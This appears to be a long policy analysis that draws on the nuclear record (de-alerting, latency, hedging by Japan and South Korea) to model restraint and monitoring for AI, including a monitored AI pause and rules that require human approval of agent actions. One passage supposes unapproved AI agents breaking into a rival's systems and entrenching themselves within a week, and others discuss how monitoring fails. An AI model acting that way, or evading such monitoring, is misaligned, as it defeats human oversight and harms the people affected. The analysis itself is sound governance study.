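In support of de-alerting, a text published by Hoover Press argues that today's forces are already prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, calls the re-alerting race a myth. UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) calls the case for high alert circular, because each side keeps forces on alert in response to the other's. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* attributes the disagreement to one side worrying mostly about a launch by mistake and the other about deliberate aggression.

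According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), changes in nuclear alert are a key part of crises between India and Pakistan, even when warheads are kept separate from launchers. All parties know what to look for, but they can still misread the signs. Separation has therefore not removed the danger of a race, though it has left room for visible steps before a launch.

The reserve removes much of the objection about land-based missiles, because readying them a few hours early brings no lasting advantage if hundreds of enemy warheads will survive regardless. Bailey and Barish's objection is stronger for submarines, because a first strike could destroy the leaders and communications needed to order retaliation while the crews were still preparing. A reserve gives its owner more time to respond only if the owner can still use it after the other side has acted.

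### Gan's model of an AI pause

Gan quantifies this reasoning for a frontier AI pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each decides whether to keep the pause or secretly develop stronger models.

The model assigns each country one of four payoffs. Surviving is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

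cooperation: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

unanswered breakout: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

waiting while the rival advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, two countries deciding whether to pause face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

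The next element is the response window, w. For a secret advance by the follower, Gan sets w to the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice the six-month lag, because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes.

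Monitoring of intensity m produces a finding at random, on average m times a month while someone is cheating. The chance of at least one finding inside the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If the leader finds out in time it restarts, and the follower gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the follower gets 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the leader also prefers 1.0 to the 0.6 it would get by waiting. Cheating does not pay if

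e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

So halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. At 12 months, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27 per unit of m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept more than

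m = (C − R) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month.

The required monitoring is therefore affordable only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, a threshold Gan calls the critical window.

Computing power continues to grow during the pause, which leaves others less time to respond even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, research capacity doubles every year. If a follower starts cheating at month 12, its own researchers can work twice as fast as they could at the start. Catching up then takes 8.61 months, more than half as long as it would have at the start, because the ideas that spread from the leader do not depend on the follower's computing power.

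| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, at month 18.9, the countries would rather race than pay. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

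If the leader needs one month to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Doubling computing power every three months instead of six also moves the date to month 10.9. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable.

Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with computing power equal to the leader's would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could start at the baseline cost, though one could at half that cost.

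### How much the model can bear

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The dates depend on those choices, and other reasonable choices change the result greatly. In the scenario that supplies the rest of Gan's numbers, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe rather than 40. A leader facing that risk would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

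The time others have to respond also depends on what counts as a lasting advantage. Gan treats being overtaken as the decisive loss. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

Deterrence in this model is also much weaker than prevention. At the threshold, a country that cheats has only a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. It holds back because cheating is no better on average than cooperating. A government that misjudged the odds, or cared more about winning than about the average result, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed.

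Reducing the chance of an unanswered breakout to 10 per cent would take ln(10) / 12 ≈ 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, over three times what the countries will pay for. Even if they spent as much as they were willing to, the chance would still be about 51 per cent. Given these figures, Gan's agreement seems to rely on the other side's caution more than it protects against a determined cheat.

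### A one-week window

A policy-only restraint on a finished AI system could leave much less time. Suppose that agents working without approval could secure a lasting advantage within a week, perhaps by breaking into a rival's systems and entrenching themselves there. A week is 0.23 months. With Gan's payoffs unchanged, the monitoring needed is

m = 0.383 / 0.23 ≈ 1.7 findings a month,

against the 0.056 that the parties will pay for. That is some thirty times too many. Monitoring would cost each side about 45, to protect a gain of 1.5.

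However, 1.7 findings a month is a modest technical demand. It means roughly a 5 per cent chance of discovery each day, and an automatic comparison of a bank's payment records with signed approvals could easily do better. The calculation fails because it uses a price per finding that Gan chose for monitoring a pause between countries, whereas software that checks every transaction may cost almost nothing extra to run more often.

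The next table changes one input at a time and shows what would make the restraint affordable again.

| Input | Gan's value | Value needed for a one-week window |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cost per unit of m | 27 | About 0.9 or less |
| Payoff from an unanswered breakout | 3.2 | About 2.52 or less |
| Payoff from cooperating | 2.5 | About 3.16 or more |

Cheaper monitoring is the most promising of these options when a breach leaves a record outside the operator's control. It helps much less with a rule that a person must approve every action, because the operator holds the evidence of a breach.

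Penalties can reduce the payoff from a breakout even if they don't arrive within the week, as long as the cheating party expects them. If the breach has an even chance of eventually being discovered, a penalty worth about 1.4, nearly the whole gain from cooperating, would be enough to deter it. But someone must still be able to impose that penalty on a party that by then has a lasting advantage.

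Raising the value of cooperation is much harder. Even if the joint pause carried no risk of catastrophe, its payoff would rise only to 2.8, and the monitoring needed would still be about thirteen times what the parties would accept.

It may be easier to lengthen the window. If the advantage came from moving money, a bank could cap the agent's daily payments at a thirtieth of what the agent could otherwise send. An advantage that took one week to gain would then take thirty weeks, or about 6.9 months, just enough to meet Gan's condition. The bank would have to control the cap, because an operator that could remove both the cap and the approval rule would still need only a week.

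All these figures assume an instant response. If the other party takes three days to act, only four days remain in which a finding is useful, and the required rate rises to 2.9 a month. If it takes a week, no amount of monitoring helps. With windows this short, the response has to be arranged in advance, for example by giving a provider standing authority to cut off access.

### Leaving with notice

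A party can also end a restraint openly and lawfully. If it announces its exit and waits out a notice period, others can start to respond before the breakout begins:

time needed to act ≤ notice period + response window.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period would extend a one-week window for others to act to about fourteen weeks, but it would not help against a party planning a secret breakout, which would give no notice.

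According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993 but reversed its decision before the notice period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. Many governments do not accept the withdrawal as valid, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

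North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006, more than three and a half years after its second announcement. Other governments had far longer than the treaty's three months and still did not prevent the test. An effective response therefore requires both enough time and a measure that somebody is willing to use.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. The concern is that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match its members and begin building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. START required six months and the Washington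 Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The four-month notice period is designed to protect the member that leaves. The remaining members have the opposite interest, since they may need more than four months to prepare for that member's return to unrestricted development. The departing member could also spend the notice period buying chips and hiring staff, so that it could start at full speed the day its obligations ended. A ban on such preparations during the notice period would help, though inspectors would have to check compliance.

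The notice period for lifting a restraint on an existing AI system has to be based on how long others need to respond. Construction times are no guide, because nobody has to build anything. If customers or regulators need two months to replace a supplier or secure their own systems, and the response window is a week, the contract should require the supplier to give at least seven or eight weeks' notice before removing human approval.

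## Why most nuclear-capable states stayed unarmed

When the holder of a restraint could drop it before others could respond, the restraint lasts only if the holder prefers to keep it. Most states with nuclear latency, the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, have stayed unarmed. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries gained this ability between 1939 and 2012, and that only 10 of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

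### What the count measures

Fuhrmann and Tkach treat a country as having nuclear latency once it has a facility for enrichment or reprocessing. Unlike some earlier studies, they do not rely on the presence of car factories and radio makers. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants and records, among other things, whether each one served a military purpose, had foreign help or may have been secret.

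A country counts as nuclear-capable even if it has only a laboratory that can produce grams of plutonium. Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, therefore distinguishes partial latency, meaning laboratory work, from full latency, meaning a plant able to make enough material for at least one bomb. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review, the book's revised count is 13 countries that stopped at partial latency, 10 that stopped at full latency and 10 that acquired nuclear weapons. Just under a third of the 33 countries acquired weapons, but half of the 20 that could make enough material for a bomb did.

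Neither fraction measures how often restraint fails. The United States built its first enrichment and reprocessing plants to make bombs, so its arming was not a failure of restraint. Staying unarmed does not prove restraint either. Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1990 but lost the Gulf War before it could finish.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better test, because its members made an explicit promise. Six of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons had them before the treaty existed. India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. That leaves North Korea as the only state that made the promise and then armed. This record makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, since a government that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, also lists illicit programmes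 in Iraq, Syria and Libya in an article for Asterisk. None of them produced a weapon.

A failure rate must also cover a period of time. Suppose 20 states each keep the option of building a bomb for 25 years, and one of them builds one. That is one failure in 500 state-years, or 0.2 per cent per state per year. The raw count of 10 in 31 can't give an annual rate, because it leaves out how long each state held back and whether it did so deliberately.

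### What held them back

Few experts in the early nuclear age expected so many states that could build a bomb to stay unarmed. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make a bomb had so far made one. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a study naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Of the eight, only China and Israel had done so by then, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never have. Robichaud thinks the forecasters were wrong to assume that the barriers were technological, because most governments that could have built a bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it.

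A state whose ally guaranteed its security had less need of a bomb and risked losing that protection if it built one. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that would forgo nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes a 1975 cable in which the American ambassador to South Korea urged Washington to make clear that a planned reprocessing plant put the whole security relationship at risk.

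Building nuclear weapons was also expensive. Fuhrmann cites one estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A small arsenal would cost far less, but it would still take money from other uses. Sanctions could add to the cost. They have a mixed record against determined governments, though Robichaud credits the threat of sanctions with deterring others.

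A state that moved towards a bomb also risked being attacked before it had one. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear plants. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, notes that hedging often reflects the lack of a domestic consensus for a bomb. A latent programme lets a divided government put off the decision, but a foreign threat can settle it in favour of arming. Mao Zedong pushed hard for nuclear weapons after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955.

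Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty keeping the region free of nuclear weapons. The treaty helped neighbours assure one another that none was arming, which removed a reason for any of them to start. But a norm's influence is hard to measure, because a government that sees no use for a bomb gives up very little by signing. Guarantees, export controls, sanctions and treaties also developed over the same decades, which makes it impossible to tell from the historical record how much each contributed.

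### Deterrence without a bomb

Some states may have benefited from being able to build nuclear weapons even though they didn't build them. In 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that whether it had to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann calls this strategy latent nuclear deterrence and describes three ways it can work.

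Kukoč was attempting deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to punish its rivals by acquiring a bomb. Rivals may hold back because a nuclear-armed neighbour would limit what they can do for decades. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Deterrence by doubt depends on rivals being unsure whether the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. It had none, and the coalition attacked despite the doubt.

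A threat to build a bomb deters an attack if

gain from attacking < (p − q) × d × c.

Here c is the harm the rival expects from the new bomb, p is the chance that the state builds one if attacked, and q is the chance that it builds one if not attacked. The factor d, between 0 and 1, discounts harm that arrives late, since the leader who ordered the attack may have left office by then. The formula expresses Fuhrmann's argument in symbols and shows what his three conditions for success do.

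His first condition is an enrichment or reprocessing plant that rivals know about. The plant raises p because rivals have less time to stop the work, and it raises d because the punishment comes sooner. The stakes must also be high, since a government will accept the drawbacks of arming only to protect something vital. Finally, rivals must believe that the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone, which keeps q low. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, p − q is 0.7. If q rises to 0.7 because rivals come to think the state will probably arm anyway, p − q falls to 0.1 and the threat loses six-sevenths of its force.

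An attacker that expects to destroy the plants may even think p is lower than q. The right-hand side is then negative, and the programme becomes a reason to attack. Reassurance matters less for a threat of delayed attack, because few governments expect a surprise nuclear strike. But the war may end before the bomb is ready. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month.

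Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) applies similar reasoning to states that use their nuclear programmes to extract concessions. In 1973, Spain showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly, which amounted to a request for more protection. According to Brewer, Volpe finds that this kind of bargaining works best when a state is able to produce fissile material but has not gone much further. A less capable state can't make its threat to build a bomb believable, while a much more capable one struggles to convince anyone that it will stop once it gets what it wants.

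Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, argues instead that being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, as long as the state can still reassure others. He and Volpe therefore agree that reassurance is necessary but disagree about how long it remains possible. Threatening to build a bomb also works only if the target country doesn't want it built. If Washington decided to welcome a Japanese bomb, as Donald Trump has done in the past, Japan could no longer use the prospect of one to influence the United States.

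States may also fail to carry out threats of this kind. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel had a bomb by 1967, but Egypt never acquired one.

### Does latency pay?

The statistical studies disagree on whether nuclear latency deters other states. Fuhrmann and Tkach reported preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

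Fuhrmann's later work tries to explain the difference by separating restrained programmes from unrestrained ones. He calls a programme unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb and do not intend to turn back, and the project is a high priority with broad domestic support. Drawing on 20 case studies and statistical models, he finds that states with enrichment or reprocessing and a restrained programme had fewer crises and closer foreign policy alignment with their rivals. Their rivals were also less likely to arm, and those allied with the United States received more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred less reliably and brought a risk of preventive attack and arms races.

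Mehta and Whitlark may have found no benefit because they averaged over restrained and unrestrained programmes, which could hide a benefit that only restrained states get. But a state's circumstances also affect whether it acquires enrichment plants. A state in a dangerous region is more likely both to want latency and to face coercion, while a rich and secure state can easily exercise restraint and would probably have few crises even without nuclear plants. Fuhrmann uses methods intended to isolate cause and effect, but according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, his own theory predicts that the benefits "may be small and inconsistently obtained".

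Iran has since become the hardest case for the theory. Brewer argues that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and still failed to deter Israel and the United States, and Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, reports that the strikes have made Iran less confident in staying at the threshold. Fuhrmann could answer that Iran did not meet the restraint condition, since he had written two months before the first strikes that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. But if the condition depends on what rivals privately believe, nobody can be sure that a state meets it until those rivals decide whether to attack.

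Fuhrmann (2026) returned to the question in August in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* He kept the three conditions and still judged Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed, because all three can make bomb material and few foreigners think they are building a weapon. They are also US allies, so it would be hard to tell whether their latency or their alliance was deterring an enemy.

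### Do these reasons apply to AI?

An AI company's nearest equivalent to an ally would be an insurer or government customer that offers it something valuable on condition that it keeps requiring human approval for its agents' actions. The resemblance is limited because a security guarantee replaces the protection a bomb would have provided, but an insurance policy does not replace the work unsupervised agents would have done. Many customers also want less human approval, including the business users who chose Claude Code's auto mode. An alliance between states could come closer to the nuclear case if a government with advanced AI protected others from AI-enabled attacks in return for their restraint.

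Regulators can fine a company that breaks a legal requirement, but a company that withdraws a voluntary promise may have broken no law. Customers can punish it by switching to a competitor, but only if one still keeps the restraint. Other governments could punish a state with sanctions or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. Fuhrmann observes that preventive strikes become less attractive when a nuclear programme has many sites, and operators can copy a model to new sites far more easily than they can move centrifuges.

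Unused autonomy probably gives a company very little leverage. "Keep your approval rule or we will drop ours" has the same form as Nasser's threat. It works only if the rival would mind and believes that the company would otherwise keep its rule. But companies tend to loosen approval as models improve, so a rival will expect that to happen anyway, which puts q close to p in the formula. A company can change a setting in seconds, before anyone could intervene, but that doesn't change the rival's expectation. Being suspected of secretly ignoring its own rule doesn't help the company either, because it gives competitors a reason to ignore theirs.

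Above all, restraint costs a company money every day, which is not true of an unarmed state. Suppose a company requires human approval for its AI agents' actions, and 100 employees each spend an hour a day on this at $60 an hour. The rule costs $6,000 a day, or $1.5 million over 250 working days. If dropping it carries a 50 per cent chance of a $20 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10 million, equal to nearly seven years of savings. If the approval work doubles every year, total savings exceed the expected penalty in under three years, so a fixed penalty deters less as the company uses its agents more.

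Approval also prevents mistakes. In the same example, it pays for itself if it prevents more than $30,000 worth of damage in a five-day week. This may be the best commercial reason to keep approval, but the reason will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, unless the number or importance of their actions grows fast enough to compensate.

One argument that the nuclear reasons could carry over to AI is that governments created most of them on purpose. Healey's pessimism fitted the record when he wrote in 1960. The treaty, the export controls and the stronger inspections all came later, and Robichaud points out that building a robust system took three decades and several shocks. Governments could similarly make companies liable for what their agents do without approval, or refuse to buy from suppliers that do not require approval. If an agent needed a signature only for the ten most dangerous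 things it does in a year, the rule would add almost no burden for its operator, so even a modest penalty could outweigh the gain from breaking it.

One argument against applying the nuclear record to AI is that nuclear restraint had to hold in only perhaps twenty states at a time, because most countries never had the necessary plants. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance that at least one of 20 independent holders breaks out in a given year is about 4 per cent. With 1,000 holders, which copied software could easily have, it is 86 per cent. Robichaud also traces the nuclear taboo to the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a norm against autonomous AI would have no such event behind it.

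The two arguments apply to different kinds of restraint. The reasons states stayed unarmed probably also hold for narrow limits on rare and dangerous actions, especially when only a few governments or companies can carry out such actions. They offer little support for a general rule that a person must approve everyday work, which many operators would have to follow and which would become a greater burden as use grows.

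### Making restraint credible

Even a party that intends to stay restrained may have trouble convincing others that it will. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. They call this a decisive strategic advantage and doubt that anyone knows whether it is possible. A rival might attack first out of fear of such an advantage, so the United States would benefit from a believable promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

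In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The United States first makes a commitment of size m. The rival then either starts a war, which costs each side c, or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive United States would gain V by doing so, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The table gives the payoffs to an aggressive United States once it has the advantage.

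| Commitment | If it exploits the advantage | If it holds back | It holds back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a promise that costs m to break | V − m | 0 | m is at least V |
| Sunk cost: m spent in advance | V − m | −m | Never |
| Escrow: a deposit of m, returned for good behaviour | V − m | 0 | m is at least V |

Tying hands usually means making a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken. It can work without revealing a government's intentions, because a large enough penalty restrains even an aggressive one. But Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone is enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

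Sunk costs fail because m appears in both columns and cancels out. Paying them also doesn't identify the restrained type. Suppose war costs 10 and exploiting the advantage is worth 100. A restrained United States would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 110 because it would also gain the chance to exploit its advantage. Spending on safety research is a weak signal for a similar reason. Developers have their own reasons to want models that follow instructions, so they would pay for much of that research anyway.

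With escrow, a country backs its promise with property instead of its reputation. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The deposit would have to be enormous, and a country powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack.

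The surest commitment would remove the option altogether. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. This would turn a policy-only restraint into a technical one, but nobody yet knows how to make refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to check the systems they know about and confirm that no secret ones exist. Even a system that passed every check might invent something the armed forces could use without it, or help build a successor that lacked these limits.

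A promise need not remove all doubt to prevent a war. In the model, a rival does better by waiting as long as

chance of exploitation < c / (rival's loss from exploitation).

If exploitation would be four times as bad for a rival as war, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance of exploitation below 25 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would exploit one, the risk is 30 per cent. Commitments that cut the 60 per cent to 40 would reduce the risk to 20 per cent, so the rival would wait. Patell and Guest therefore think that several imperfect measures together could help, even though none would satisfy a rival that was sure of the worst.

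Two problems affect nearly all of these measures. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a commitment has to bind a country even after it has become much stronger. If AI brings rapid economic growth, a deposit that looks huge today may be trivial by the time it matters. A company faces a smaller version of the problem when it promises human approval for agents that are not yet good enough to work alone. It gives up little by keeping the promise at first, but much more once the agents can work without approval.

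The other is the type shift problem. Leaders change, both when new people take office and when power alters the aims of those already there, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next will do. American support for the nuclear agreement with Iran, for instance, ended after a new president took office. Patell and Guest suggest continuing diplomacy, which would give rivals regular evidence of current intentions, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike could be over well before then.

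## Telling settled restraint from hedging

Two governments can keep the same promise not to build nuclear weapons for quite different reasons. One has given up the idea of building them, so its restraint is settled even if it still has the equipment. The other is hedging and wants to be able to drop the promise quickly. Outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, because the two countries' plants may be identical and intentions are much harder to see than equipment.

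### Levite's account of hedging

In the 1960s, forecasters wrongly predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again*, nuclear policy scholar Ariel Levite argued that many states had instead reversed their weapons programmes, held back or hedged, mainly because the United States had created a political climate that encouraged restraint. Levite added that some of them might still return to developing weapons.

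In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) separate three positions that people often confuse. They use "latency" more narrowly than most, for capabilities that a state builds up without planning a weapons option. A hedging state acquires the capabilities on purpose but holds back for the time being. A threshold state is the most advanced kind of hedger, able to produce at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. A state that has already made a bomb's core and other parts has passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them.

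A threshold state needs fissile material, the ability to design and build a warhead, a way to deliver it, armed forces trained to handle it, and a strategy for benefiting from the option without exercising it. A civilian energy programme can explain the plants that make fissile material, but not warhead design or military training. The IAEA's mandate covers only fissile material and related activities, so inspectors don't check much of the most revealing work.

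Levite and Dalton consider any single indicator unreliable. Inspectors already ask whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, and the two authors add three further tests:

- Compatibility: do the scale and order of the work fit its stated purpose? Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium had no plausible civilian use.
- Cohesion: do separate activities add up to a known route to a weapon?
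- Consistency: does the programme have what civilian programmes normally have, such as safety rules and liability arrangements?

### Narang's three kinds of hedger

The political scientist Vipin Narang asks what a hedging state is waiting for. His questions, in order, are whether the state faces an acute threat, whether a great power formally guarantees its security, and whether its politicians agree that they want a bomb (Shaw 2022, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*).

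| Type of hedging | Acute threat? | Formal guarantee? | Domestic consensus for a bomb? | What would move the state towards weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No | Not decisive | Not decisive | A serious new threat |
| Insurance | Yes | Yes | Not decisive | Losing the guarantee, or ceasing to trust it |
| Hard | Yes | No | No | Agreement at home to build one |

These changes can move a state from one kind of hedging to another without leading straight to a bomb. A technical hedger that acquires a dangerous neighbour may find an ally and become an insurance hedger. If the ally leaves, the state may become a hard hedger while its politicians argue over whether to build weapons. Only a threatened state that has a domestic consensus for weapons and no ally's guarantee goes on to build them. It can build them openly if it is too strong for others to stop, or under the protection of a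 great power that has other priorities. Narang expects most future attempts to be secret, because most remaining candidates are too weak to build weapons openly.

Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored getting nuclear weapons. Narang's theory therefore cannot explain why other states, some with advanced nuclear industries, never seriously considered getting them. This matters here because a technical hedger and a state with settled restraint can look the same, since neither faces an acute threat and both may have enrichment plants.

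### Japan and South Korea compared

Japan is Narang's main example of insurance hedging. South Korea also faces a nuclear-armed North Korea and relies on an American guarantee, so it meets the same conditions.

Japan has had reprocessing technology since the 1970s and also enriches uranium. Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, though they find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. South Korea, by contrast, sought advance American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in talks on its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, but did not get it, according to Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (2026).

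Seoul has since made some progress. At a summit in October 2025, Donald Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed to expand South Korea's enrichment and reprocessing rights and to support its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. Formal talks on carrying out the agreements opened in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*). Ji (2026) reported in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that by November, delays in promised South Korean investment were holding back nuclear cooperation. 유 (2026) wrote in *높아진 '핵잠수함, 농축·재처리 허들' 어떻게 넘어야 하나* that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress that month may make the plans even harder to carry out.

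The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but they complicate the assessment because they give South Korea a reason other than a bomb to want enriched uranium. An enrichment plant could later produce uranium for either use. Levite and Dalton also warn that states can exempt material for permitted military uses from ordinary safeguards.

Both countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan has also committed, in its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The cabinet proposed the principles in 1967 and parliament confirmed them in 1971, according to *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a Chinese state-media column hostile to Japan's current government. Lu points out that Japan broke the rule on entry during the Cold War, when a secret agreement let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call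 at its ports under certain conditions.

Japanese officials became less definite in 2026. From July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi repeatedly called for discussion of nuclear policy "without taboo". In October, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that Japan was still upholding its three non-nuclear principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in new security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the government was considering an exception that would allow nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The exception was modelled on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, about a temporary port call by an American ship. The government planned to decide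 by the end of the year.

The exception, which Lu treats as a first step towards a Japanese bomb, concerns American weapons. It could reduce Japan's reasons to build its own by making American protection more believable. A change to the rules against possessing or producing weapons would be a much stronger sign of hedging.

South Korea's government has repeatedly said that, because of the threat of sanctions, it does not intend to build nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, in *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). President Lee continues to seek a Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons. If sanctions are the main reason for restraint, that restraint may weaken when the threat does. Other South Koreans are more open about wanting the option. Levite and Dalton report that many politicians and some former officials call for "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly mean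 the capability to develop weapons. In June Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned that such talk could complicate Korea-US negotiations over nuclear submarines, according to Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*.

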